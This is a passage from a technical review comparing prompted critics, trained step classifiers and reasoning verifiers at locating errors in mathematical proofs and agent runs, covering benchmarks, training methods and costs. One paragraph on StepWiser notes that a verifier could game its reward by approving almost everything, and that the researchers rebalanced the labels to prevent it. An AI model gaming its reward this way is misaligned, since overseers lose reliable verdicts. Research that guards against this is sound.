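| Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 | 61.8 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

The StepFinder classifier narrowly beats GPT-4o on all five sets when GPT-4o sees the whole log at once, but loses on all five when GPT-4o uses ErrorProbe. It also loses on all five when ErrorProbe runs on StepFinder's own 9-billion-parameter base model, whereas in mathematics the trained classifier beat the prompted critic when both used the same model. StepFinder was trained only on planted errors, and agent runs vary far more than written solutions.

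SOAP, the researchers' own method, neither prompts a critic nor trains a classifier. It runs each step through an open model and averages the model's internal states into a vector. Most steps in failed runs are ordinary, so the researchers can find directions in which ordinary steps have large components and faulty ones smaller components. The less a step's vector extends in those directions, the higher its error score S. The program then adjusts the score:

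S̃(i) = S(i) + γB(i)

B(i) is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much the model's attention links them to step i, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction is needed because a mistake's consequences, such as a string of failed retries, often look worse than the mistake itself.

SOAP beats every prompted method on four of the five sets. But Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used step labels from a fifth of the runs to choose its settings, so it is not entirely label-free. The handcrafted Who&When test set has only about 29 runs, so SOAP's 13-point lead there is a difference of about four runs.

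Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, trained a small detector, OAT, on about 100 successful runs. OAT learns how a model's internal states normally develop over a run and flags steps that depart from that pattern. On tool-using runs where several steps can be at fault, OAT had an F1 of 0.44. A prompted GPT-5 scored 0.18, which is lower than the 0.26 from picking one step at random.

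On Who&When, OAT's three most suspicious steps included the decisive step in 45% of runs, while GPT-5's answers included it in 28%. This comparison makes OAT look better than it is, because one random guess was right 13.7% of the time, so three different guesses would succeed in about 41% of runs. OAT's ranking of the steps is better evidence. It ranks a faulty step as more suspicious than a sound one about 76% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-5. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues made OAT name a single step, it did worse than ErrorProbe on four of the five sets with the same base model.

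*AgenTracer* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to reason about a failed run before naming the step where the error occurred. Without a reference solution, it scored 20.7% on the handcrafted part of Who&When and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 19.0%, a difference of one run in 58. On the automated part, Claude led by 38.8% to 37.3%. Qwen3-8B, a prompted model of the same size as the trained one, scored 3.5% on the handcrafted part and 5.6% on the automated part, so training can make a small model about as accurate as a much larger critic.

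Other work on agents mostly tests how well methods identify successful runs, not how well they locate errors. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores a step by how much more probable it became after reinforcement learning, and reports step accuracy close to that of a purpose-trained method, but most of its tests concern choosing or predicting successful runs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a prompted model prefers a successful run to a failed one, which the model can do without locating the error in the failed run.

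### Where the ordering holds

The best prompted critics are clearly better than the best trained classifiers at locating errors in long reasoning and errors sorted by reasoning pattern. On images, the critics score about a point higher once both have the same extracted facts. In agent runs, the result depends on how the critic is prompted, and a critic with a simple prompt does worse than the classifier.

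The order reverses on the soundness errors in *PRMBench*, where a trained classifier outperforms every prompted critic. Classifiers also beat many weaker critics, including most of those tested on DeltaBench's mathematics problems.

No fair comparison exists yet for programming or for the logic tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake. The critics there are strong general models, and they are compared with classifiers trained on mathematics or with a small model from 2023. A fair test would need a modern classifier trained on good step labels from the same subject.

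## What happens when a model is trained to check steps and also reasons before it judges?

Prompted critics write out their reasoning before they judge, and step classifiers are trained to check steps, so when one beats the other, either the reasoning or the training could be the cause. Trained reasoning verifiers have both, so comparing them with critics and classifiers built on the same base model can show what each contributes.

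Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has the most complete set of published scores for this comparison. Gadetsky and colleagues had it judge steps without training or reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had it write eight critiques of each solution and took a vote among them. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained it to check steps, once with written reasoning and once without.

| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, average F1 on *ProcessBench* | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
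|---|---|---|
| Not trained to check | 37.2 | 52.2 |
| Trained to check | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Reasoning adds 15 points to the untrained model's score. Training adds 30 points when the model judges without reasoning and 13.5 when it reasons first. Reasoning adds nothing after training. The prompts differ between the three papers, so only the large gaps are reliable, but both trained scores come from the same experiment.

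For that experiment, Rahman and colleagues collected 64,000 solutions to 8,000 problems and had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, check each solution 16 times, explaining its verdict on every step. They took the majority verdict on each step and kept one check that agreed with all of these verdicts. They trained one version of the 14B model to write only the verdicts and another to write the explanations as well. The first version works like a step classifier, although it outputs the words "correct" and "incorrect" instead of a score. The researchers tried six ways of producing the training data, and the version without explanations scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher each time.

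That version still depends on reasoning, which the labelling model did in advance. But the labels don't have to come from a stronger model. When the researchers had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct check the solutions itself, training on its majority verdicts gave a score of 65.1, so the larger checker accounts for only about 2 points of the gain. The unsupervised classifier from Gadetsky and colleagues learned from the same 14B model's next-word probabilities instead of its written checks, and scored only 48.4. Written checks therefore seem to make better training data, although the two studies also used different solutions.

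### When writing out the reasoning helps

Other experiments from 2025 found a large benefit from reasoning. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason at length from the output of DeepSeek-R1. The model averaged 60.0 on *ProcessBench* when trained to write only verdicts, and 75.2, from a single reading of each solution, when the same training data also included reasoning and code checks.

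The labels began as rollout labels, with a change to deal with wrong steps that a model can still recover from. Let c_t be the share of continuations that reach the right answer after step t. The usual rule accepts a step if c_t is above zero. Zhao and colleagues instead compared it with the value before the step:

P_t = c_t / c_(t−1)

A step counted as correct if P_t, the success rate of continuations after the step divided by the rate before it, was at least 0.8. A step that lowered the success rate from 60% to 45% had a ratio of 0.75, so it counted as wrong even though 45% of continuations still succeeded. This rule raised the single-reading score from 73.2 to 75.2.

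QwQ-32B then checked each step in words and wrote a short Python program to test it. The researchers ran the program and gave QwQ the output before it judged the step. They discarded a solution if any of QwQ's judgments differed from the rollout labels, which removed about half of the data and left 23,000 examples, all from MATH problems.

To see which part of the checking helped, they trained and tested versions of the 7B model that wrote different things before each verdict. The scores use a vote of eight wherever the model writes something before its verdict:

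| Written before each verdict | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.0 |
| Code, not run | 64.2 |
| Code, run | 69.6 |
| Reasoning in words | 78.8 |
| Words and code, run | 80.5 |

Written reasoning alone accounts for most of the gain, and code adds less than two points. Code helps correct calculation errors. In one published case, the verifier's analysis accepted the claim that cos 86° equals sin 2°, when it equals sin 4°, and running the program corrected the mistake.

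*GenPRM* (April 2025) claimed that this small model could beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step classifier ten times its size. It scores 80.5 overall to the classifier's 78.3 when it takes a vote over eight readings, but it does not beat the classifier with a single reading. The classifier also stays ahead on GSM8K, by 87.3 to 81.0. Both models' overall scores were well below the 87.9 that o1-mini had reached with one answer and no training for the task.

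In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found an even larger gap when they trained both designs on the same rollout labels. At 7 billion parameters, their step classifier averages 39.7 on *ProcessBench* and their reasoning verifier averages 61.9. The verifier reads one section of a solution at a time, reasons about it and gives a verdict. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the verdict matched the label and 0 otherwise. For one small model, about 70% of the labels were "correct", so a verifier could have received a high reward by approving almost everything. To prevent this, the researchers removed examples until the two labels were equally common.

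The models in this comparison also differ in training method, since the classifier learned by supervised training and the reasoning model by reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues varied reasoning and training method separately and found that both reasoning and reinforcement learning contributed.

Reasoning most likely did not help in *ScalePRM* because of the base model. Rahman and colleagues started from a model without extended reasoning, which they list as a limitation. It learned to write explanations by imitating examples, and Xiong and colleagues report that verifiers trained this way soon stop improving. But GenPRM also learned by imitation and gained 15 points, so imitation seems to work well enough when the base model can already reason.

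The size of the gain also depends on how good the model without reasoning is. Zhao and colleagues' verdict-only model scores 60.0, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on a much larger filtered set, reaches 73.5 without writing any reasoning. GenPRM scores less than two points higher than that with a single reading. Reasoning therefore seems to make up for a shortage of good labels more than it improves what a 7B model can do at best.

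### What training adds to a model that already reasons

Khalifa and colleagues also had their verifier, ThinkPRM (April 2025), reason before judging, but they trained it differently. They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview to check solutions from PRM800K step by step, sampling four checks for each solution. They kept a check only if it was at most 4,096 tokens long and its verdict on every step matched the human label. This gave them 1,000 checks with about 8,000 step labels, of which 7.7% mark a wrong step. They then trained four reasoning models to imitate these checks.

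| F1, before → after training | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Unusable replies, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 → 76.3 | 5.4 → 75.7 | 51.4% → 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 → 73.4 | 45.7 → 74.0 | 18.2% → 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 → 87.3 | 67.8 → 85.7 | 13.3% → 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 → 73.1 | 55.5 → 73.2 | 7.9% → 15.1% |

These numbers look like the *ProcessBench* scores elsewhere but measure performance on an easier task. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution, so a verifier could score well without finding the error. The published scores for random guessing, 39.1 and 32.7, are also too low for balanced F1, where a coin flip on this task would score 50, but close to what it would get on an ordinary F1 for recognising correct solutions. ThinkPRM-14B's 87.3 on OlympiadBench is therefore not comparable with o1-mini's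 87.2.

Part of the improvement came from getting the models to do the task as asked. Half of the smallest model's replies were unusable before training. A better prompt also helped the larger models. When Khalifa and colleagues asked for the index of the first wrong step before the yes-or-no answer, the untrained 14B model's score rose from 72.8 to 77.7 on OlympiadBench and from 67.8 to 76.6 on Omni-MATH. The new prompt produced between a third and a half of the gain from training for the 14B model, and two thirds to three quarters of it for QwQ.

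The researchers also trained the same 14B model as a step classifier on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K. ThinkPRM, trained on about 1% as many labels, beat it by up to 8 points on *ProcessBench*. But the researchers took the classifier's score for the last step as its verdict on the whole solution, and, as in the flamingo example, a classifier can rate later steps as correct after flagging an earlier one. Using its lowest step score instead might have narrowed the gap.

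### Labels from a proof assistant

The training data for ThinkPRM and GenPRM came from problems with short answers. *LeanPRM*, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released in October 2026, extends the approach to proofs. They took about 17,800 theorem statements from public collections and had a Claude model, mostly Claude Sonnet 5, try to prove each one. The model wrote every step twice, as a sentence of ordinary mathematics and as a line of Lean code. It was not told to make mistakes, and it could not repair those it made because it never saw Lean's output.

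Lean then checked the code. If it accepted every line, and a second model call confirmed that the sentences matched the code, all steps counted as correct. Otherwise, the steps before the first failure counted as correct and everything from there on as incorrect.

A line of Lean code can fail even when the mathematics is right. One attempt to prove that 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1 whenever d divides n relied on a true fact about divisibility, but its code named the library theorem in a form that Lean did not accept. The second model call therefore also classified each failure as mathematical or purely formal, and could try once to repair the syntax without changing the argument. After discarding proofs with purely formal failures, the researchers had 10,634 proofs, 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect, with 152,005 step labels. They set aside 200 of these, half of them incorrect, as a test set called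 LeanPRM-Bench.

Lean checks proofs exactly, but the labels still contain errors. In an audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Filtering removed the types of failure that caused most of the labelling problems. Opus still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two most common remaining types, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think most of these are correct steps whose code failed for formal reasons. Opus is itself a prompted critic and could have missed some errors, but the "incorrect" labels are clearly much noisier than the "correct" ones.

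The verifiers started from Qwen3 models that reason before answering, and they learned by reinforcement learning. For each proof, the model wrote eight checks, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. The reward is

r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × V

where V is 1 if the verdict on the whole proof is right and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, R_step is the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts multiplied by the share of incorrect steps that it rejects. For a sound proof, it is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 if it does not.

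The cosine solution, with its error at index 2, has two correct steps and three incorrect ones under this rule. A verifier that rejects every step from index 3 onwards accepts both correct steps and catches two of the three incorrect ones, so it earns 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3, or about 0.77. Rejecting from index 1, one step too early, earns 0.65. Rejecting every step earns 0.3, and accepting every step earns 0. Balanced F1 would give no credit for either near miss, but partial credit during training rewards the model for getting closer.

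### Small trained verifiers against the models of 2026

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared the untrained Qwen3-4B with versions trained on three kinds of data, and with four commercial models that received the same instructions. Every model in the table reasons before it judges. The comparison includes no step classifier, so the results show the effect of training but not the effect of adding reasoning to a trained model.

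| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Longer run, partly on earlier data | 78.7 | 79.0 | 72.6 | 48.3 | 71.8 |
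| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

The columns use different measures. LeanPRM-Bench counts the proofs in which every step label is right, ProcessBench uses the average balanced F1, and PRMBench counts the first errors located. The other two columns score only the verdict on the whole solution, taking the plain average of accuracy on sound solutions and accuracy on flawed ones.

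The commercial models lead the 4B verifiers trained for the standard 500 updates by at least 8 points on *Hard2Verify* and 14 on IMO-GradingBench. The gaps are smaller on the three measures that require locating the error, where the best of these verifiers trails the best commercial model by about 2 points on *ProcessBench*, 1 on *PRMBench* and 6 on LeanPRM-Bench. The benchmarks with the larger gaps also contain the harder proofs, so these results don't show that small models are nearly as good at locating errors in general. Nobody has yet published exact error locations from these verifiers on *Hard2Verify*.

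Training on human labels from PRM800K raises the *ProcessBench* score by almost 9 points, while training on Lean's labels leaves it nearly unchanged. On every other benchmark, Lean's labels work better. PRM800K resembles *ProcessBench* in its problems and its short solutions. The researchers did not train on the same proofs with labels from another source, so they cannot tell how much of the gain on the other benchmarks comes from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs.

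Some of the gain again comes from better formatting. The untrained model scored 37.1 on *Hard2Verify*, worse than a coin flip, almost certainly because many of its replies had no usable labels and counted as wrong. Formatting cannot as easily explain why one trained verifier outperforms another.

The version trained to solve problems tests whether practice in mathematics is enough to improve checking. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but it checked proofs no better than before and did slightly worse on the four outside benchmarks. Pandit and colleagues had suspected that a critic needs some minimum ability to solve problems before it can check proofs, and this result does not rule that out.

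### Why the newer models score below o1-mini

The best *ProcessBench* score in this table is 84.9, from a 2026 model, yet o1-mini scored 87.9 in 2024. The two models received different instructions. Zheng and colleagues asked for the index of the earliest error, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues told each model to act as a verifier of proofs, label every step and treat everything after an error as incorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol also received extra instructions from Codex, the OpenAI coding tool used to run it.

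A model asked to verify a proof may also flag a true step that lacks a justification. The *ProcessBench* experts marked such a step wrong only if the gap affected the validity of the solution, so a stricter critic places the error too early. Something similar seems to have happened with the Lean-trained verifier, which placed 158, then 236, then 379 errors too early on *ProcessBench* at three successive checkpoints of the longer run. The researchers suspect that the difference in labelling rules is the cause, but they have not checked the individual cases.

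In the table, *ProcessBench* no longer seems to separate strong critics well. The three Claude models score within half a point of one another on it but differ by almost 5 points on IMO-GradingBench. An untrained Qwen3-8B scores 79.5 on ProcessBench, level with GPT-5.6 Sol, but 58.4 on IMO-GradingBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.2. Scores from different papers should not go into one ranking, because a ranking that put o1-mini above all four commercial models would mostly reflect prompts and conventions.

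### The 26 proofs that every commercial model mislabels

In their first run on LeanPRM-Bench, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. If their mistakes were independent, the expected number of such proofs, given the models' accuracies, would be less than one. Either these proofs are too hard for all four models, or the labels follow rules that the models had not been given.

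At least some cases are of the second kind. One proof about sums of quadratics stops after its nineteenth step without reaching the conclusion. Lean's convention makes the last step incorrect, but all four commercial models accepted every step. Each step may be fine on its own, and the prompt did not mention the convention, so the models could hardly have known which label to give. A verifier trained on LeanPRM has been trained on many examples of the convention, and the one from the longer run gave this proof the same label as Lean.

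Another proof concerns 1,985 numbers whose prime factors are all below 26. Its fifth step gives a valid argument that any set of n such numbers contains at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs whose products are perfect squares. Lean's label nevertheless places the error there, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe the count as unjustified. The count follows because, if n is above 512, two of the numbers must form such a pair, and removing them leaves n − 2 numbers, which supply at least (n − 514)/2 more pairs. Adding the first pair gives (n − 512)/2.

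The real gap is in the sixth step, which counts the square roots of the products as if every pair had a different product. Two pairs can share a product, as 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 do. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol placed the error at the sixth step, so the benchmark marked them wrong, although theirs appears to be the better answer. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 missed the gap.

The verifier from the longer run labelled 8 of the 26 proofs exactly as Lean did, but given these two examples, that is weak evidence that it finds errors the commercial models cannot. All four commercial models also correctly labelled 12 proofs that the trained verifier got wrong. The trained verifier accepted one of these even though it contains an algebraic identity with a wrong coefficient, which can be confirmed by expanding both sides.

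## How much do the two methods cost in computation, time and labels?

A step classifier takes less computation and time to run than a prompted critic, mainly because it generates no text. It needs only one pass through the network, during which a chip can process all the tokens of an existing text at the same time. A critic makes the same pass but then generates its critique one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. A critique of 4,000 tokens therefore takes about 4,000 more passes.

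### Counting operations

The usual measure of computation is the number of additions and multiplications. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, use a common estimate:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The estimate includes one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token a model reads or writes. It leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, so it is somewhat low for long critiques.

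Suppose a problem and its solution total 1,000 tokens, and a critic writes 4,000 tokens per verdict. The critic can produce eight verdicts on the same solution after processing the prompt once.

| Verifier | Tokens processed | Operations | Relative to the 7B classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B step classifier | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1 |
| 72B step classifier | 1,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 10 |
| 32B critic, one verdict | 5,000 | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 23 |
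| 32B critic, eight verdicts | 33,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 150 |
| gpt-oss-120B as critic, one verdict | 5,000 | 5.1 × 10¹³ | 4 |

The last row is low because gpt-oss-120B uses only a small part of its network for each token. LLM Stats, a site that collects model specifications and prices, lists 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at a time. The formula counts only the active ones. This model could write about 13,000 tokens before it needed as many operations as the 72B classifier, which it beat by 23 points on olympiad proofs. It ran at its highest effort setting on those proofs, so its critiques may well have been longer than 4,000 tokens. A critic therefore doesn't always need more computation than a classifier.

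### Delay

A user can wait a long time for a critic's verdict even when the total computation is modest. The chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory again for every token the critic writes, and this takes up much of the running time. With a classifier, the chip fetches them only once for the whole text.

Providers reduce the waste by serving many users with each fetch, but this slows each reply. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* shows the trade-off on Nvidia's H100 chip. A million tokens cost $0.12 at 117 tokens per second for each user, and $0.44 at 216. A critique of 4,000 tokens takes 34 seconds at the lower speed and 19 at the higher one, so cutting the wait by less than half nearly quadruples the cost.

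Voting adds much less delay than computation, because the eight critiques can run side by side if enough chips are free.

*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured both computation and time. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. A 1.5B classifier and Heimdall, a 32B model trained to reason before it judges, then each checked the solutions. All times were measured on a single H100 GPU.

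| Work on 32 solutions to one problem | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
| Classifier | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 s |
| Heimdall, one verdict per solution | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | not reported |
| Heimdall, two verdicts per solution | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 s |

The classifier added 2.0% to the computation and 0.1% to the time. Heimdall with two verdicts needed about 150 times as many operations as the classifier but took 2,000 times as long, so counting operations badly understates the difference in waiting time. Heimdall's operation count implies well over 10,000 tokens per verdict, so the 4,000 in the illustration looks low for a reasoning model on competition problems.

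This classifier gives one score for the whole solution. A step classifier of the same size should need about as little computation, because it would make the same pass and reading off a score at every separator adds almost nothing. The popular 7B step classifiers are nearly five times larger, however, and would add roughly 10% to the computation instead of 2%. Montgomery and colleagues also removed the long thinking text and gave the classifier only the final write-up. Locating errors in the thinking would require processing far more tokens.

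Their accuracy results are less relevant to locating errors, because they measure how often a method picks the right final answer, not how well it finds the faulty step. The classifier alone scored 60.8%, compared with 66.6% for taking the most common of 32 answers. Combining its scores with the answer counts gave 69.1%. With less than 22.5 minutes per problem, this combination beat Heimdall, mainly because it left more time for generating solutions.

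The gap also depends on how much the reasoning model writes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists a comparison in which a text-writing reward model took only about five times as long as a scoring one (92.5 versus 18.7 seconds per thousand samples). In another comparison, the text-writing model produced about 900 tokens and the scoring model produced one.

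### Checking each step during writing

Some systems check each new step while a model is still writing the solution, so that they can reject a bad step before the model builds on it. A classifier suits this well because it can store its intermediate results for the earlier text and process only the new step. Checking ten steps one by one then takes no more computation than checking the finished solution. Without stored results, the classifier would have to process the earlier text again at each step, for a total of about six times as many tokens in the 1,000-token example.

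A critic must write a new critique after every step. Ten critiques of 4,000 tokens each from the 32B critic would take 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, nearly 190 times the classifier's total. At 117 tokens per second, generating them would also delay the writer by almost six minutes. Critiques of a single step can be shorter, but even at 500 tokens each, ten would need 27 times the classifier's computation.

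Even a classifier can need more computation to score solutions than a small model needs to write them. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that a 1.5B model uses 9.1 trillion operations to write five solutions to a MATH problem, and that scoring them with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B raises the total to 52.0 trillion. In their beam search, which tries five versions of each step for each of five partial solutions, the total reaches 339 trillion. With about eight steps per solution, this search requires roughly 210 checks per problem. If the 32B critic wrote 500 tokens for each check, its critiques alone would take about 6,700 trillion operations.

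Classifiers can be much smaller if they read the writing model's internal states instead of its text. Fadeeva and colleagues also tested one with about 19 million parameters, which raised the total computation for five solutions only from 9.9 to 10.1 trillion operations. *HSRM* (2026) describes an even smaller classifier, with about 3,500 times fewer parameters than the 7B classifier and roughly 100,000 times fewer operations per solution. It matched the 7B classifier at choosing among solutions to grade-school problems when the solutions came from the larger writing models tested. Only people who run the writing model themselves can use these classifiers, because commercial services do not normally provide internal states.

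### Prices per thousand solutions

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. LLM Stats lists several providers' prices for gpt-oss-120B, from $0.09 for input and $0.45 for output per million tokens to $0.15 and $0.60. That model dates from August 2025 and newer open models are stronger, but it has a published score for locating errors in olympiad proofs. The table again assumes 1,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens.

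| Verifier | 1,000 solutions, one verdict each | 1,000 solutions, eight verdicts each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | $1,344 |
| gpt-oss-120B | $1.89 to $2.55 | $15 to $20 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, hardware only | $0.05 to $0.08 | one pass is enough |

The classifier's figure comes from *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026), which scored 92,160 solutions with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in an estimated 4 to 6 hours of chip time on Nvidia's L40S. The table prices each of those hours at $1.17, SemiAnalysis's figure for the hourly cost of an H100 to a large cloud company that owns it. Someone renting chips would pay more.

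Nearly all of a critic's cost comes from the tokens it writes. Caching the prompt shared by the eight Astra verdicts would save only about 4%, while a critic that wrote 15,000 tokens instead of 4,000 would cost $608 per thousand solutions for a single verdict. Accepting slower responses saves more than caching. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours, and Kimi's *Model Pricing* page lists the same discount on batch jobs for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

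The hardware figure holds only if the chip is always busy. An H100 costs about $28 a day whether or not there is anything to check. The same money buys 11,000 to 15,000 verdicts from gpt-oss-120B, or 167 from GPT-6.2 Astra. A user with a few thousand solutions a day could therefore pay less for gpt-oss-120B than for a classifier on a dedicated H100.

### Labels, training and the break-even point

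A new classifier also has to earn back the cost of its labels and training. Let L be the cost of the labels, T the cost of training, c the cost of one critic verdict and k the cost of one classifier check. The classifier becomes cheaper after

n = (L + T) / (c − k)

checks. If the critic itself writes the labels, prices hardly matter, because L is simply the number of labelling verdicts times c. And since k is tiny, n comes out a little above the number of verdicts that went into the labels.

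Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mark the first wrong step in about 32,500 solutions. Suppose the 32B critic from the illustration had written these labels instead, and a developer trained a 7B classifier on them. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as reading, so one pass over the data would take as much computation as 4,300 critic verdicts. Each classifier check takes 0.044 times the computation of a critic verdict, so the classifier would start to save computation overall after (32,500 + 4,300) / (1 − 0.044), or about 38,000 checks. With five training passes, this rises to about 56,000.

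That is a low estimate for a good step classifier. Fadeeva and colleagues used their labels to train the small classifier that reads internal states, and used an existing 7B step classifier from Qwen. The labels that Rahman and colleagues used required about a million critic checks, so the break-even point is above a million. The three million samples behind the Qwen classifiers each needed a judge's verdict as well as rollouts. At gpt-oss-120B prices, the verdicts alone would cost $5,700 to $7,700.

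Rollouts also take computation. Eight continuations per step for an eight-step solution make 64 in total. If a 7B model generates them at an average of 400 tokens each, they take 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations, slightly more than one verdict from the 32B critic.

Human labels cost far more than verdicts from prompted models. In *Hard2Verify*, grading and reviewing a solution took 153 minutes on average. At an assumed $40 an hour, that is $102, enough for about 600 verdicts from GPT-6.2 Astra or at least 40,000 from gpt-oss-120B. Labels for easier problems take less time, but a developer who needs thousands of expert-labelled proofs would recover the expense only over a very large number of checks.

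Most users don't need to train a classifier, since the Qwen classifiers are free to download. The computation, time and labels needed for training matter mainly in subjects where no good classifier exists, such as programming.

It also treats the two verdicts as equally useful, which they often are not. The survey recommends a cascade, in which a classifier screens every solution and a reasoning model examines only the uncertain or important ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 72 of the 100 *Hard2Verify* solutions with reported scores, so sending only those to a critic would save only 28% of the critic's runs, and 18 of the 82 flawed solutions would never reach it. A cascade should work better on easier problems, where the classifier's flags are more reliable.

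Using a stronger critic can also be a waste. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used prompted verifiers to filter out solutions with wrong answers. When the model writing the solutions was strong, or the problems were very easy or very hard, GPT-4o improved the results no more than Qwen2.5-7B did, and neither helped much.

### When repeated verdicts are worth paying for

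Voting over eight verdicts raised QwQ-32B-Preview's average score on *ProcessBench* from 49.1 to 71.5, but voting over as many as 16 verdicts barely changed gpt-oss-20B's score on *Hard2Verify*. Nobody has tested both models under the same conditions, so any explanation for the difference is an inference.

The most likely explanation is that many of QwQ's single greedy answers never reached a verdict. Suppose a critic names the right step in 45% of its replies, gives no verdict in 35%, and spreads the other 20% evenly over four wrong steps. A vote over eight replies, ignoring those without a verdict, would be right about 90% of the time.

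gpt-oss-20B answered at its low effort setting, where most of its readings probably missed the same gaps. The scoring differed as well, since QwQ's votes decided one location per solution and gpt-oss-20B's decided a label for every step.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* that adding votes stops helping on proofs. They wanted to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. On 108 solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university competition, the critic gpt-oss-120B rejected 41.4% of the invalid proofs with 16 votes and 39.7% with 64. On research-level proofs, the figure stayed at 35.6%. More votes give a better estimate of how often the critic objects to a proof, but they don't help if it objects to valid and invalid proofs about equally often.

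The researchers caught many more invalid proofs with the same number of tokens by dividing the work between two prompts. The first has a model search the whole proof, its halves and its quarters for possible errors. The second has a model judge 16 times whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The program rejects the proof if enough of these judgements confirm any one error. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution, this method rejected 86.2% of the invalid proofs. Training the model that judges the suspected errors raised this to 94.8%.

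Those figures use thresholds fitted to the test solutions. When Nie and colleagues set the threshold on 100 other valid proofs instead, the untrained version rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones. With its threshold set the same way, voting could not reject any solution, because even 16 objections out of 16 were not enough. The study scores verdicts on whole proofs, so it does not show how often the confirmed error is the first one.

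On *Hard2Verify*, the method used about 187,000 tokens per solution, nearly half of them to judge the suspected errors. At the prices above, a thousand solutions would cost $54 to $75 with gpt-oss-120B and about $4,800 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

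## How do the two methods fail, and how steady are their verdicts?

A verifier can pass a flawed solution, flag a sound one, or detect an error but place it at the wrong step. In their May 2026 study of how strict critics are, Zhou and colleagues call the first mistake under-critical and the second over-critical, and treat a misplaced error as a separate kind. The usual scores don't fully separate these failures. Error accuracy counts a misplaced error the same as a missed one, and an under-critical verifier can have the same balanced F1 as an over-critical one.

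Which mistake matters most depends on how the verdicts are used. The published counts for *Hard2Verify*, the benchmark of olympiad proofs, show how much two uses can differ. GPT-5 gave a verdict on every step of all 200 solutions. The published rates for the classifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, are consistent with a test on only 100 of them, 82 flawed and 18 sound, so only the shares can be compared.

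| Verifier | Flawed solutions among those it passed | Alarms that named the first wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted (200 solutions) | 10 of 46 | 107 of 154 |
| 72B step classifier (100 solutions) | 18 of 28 | 23 of 72 |

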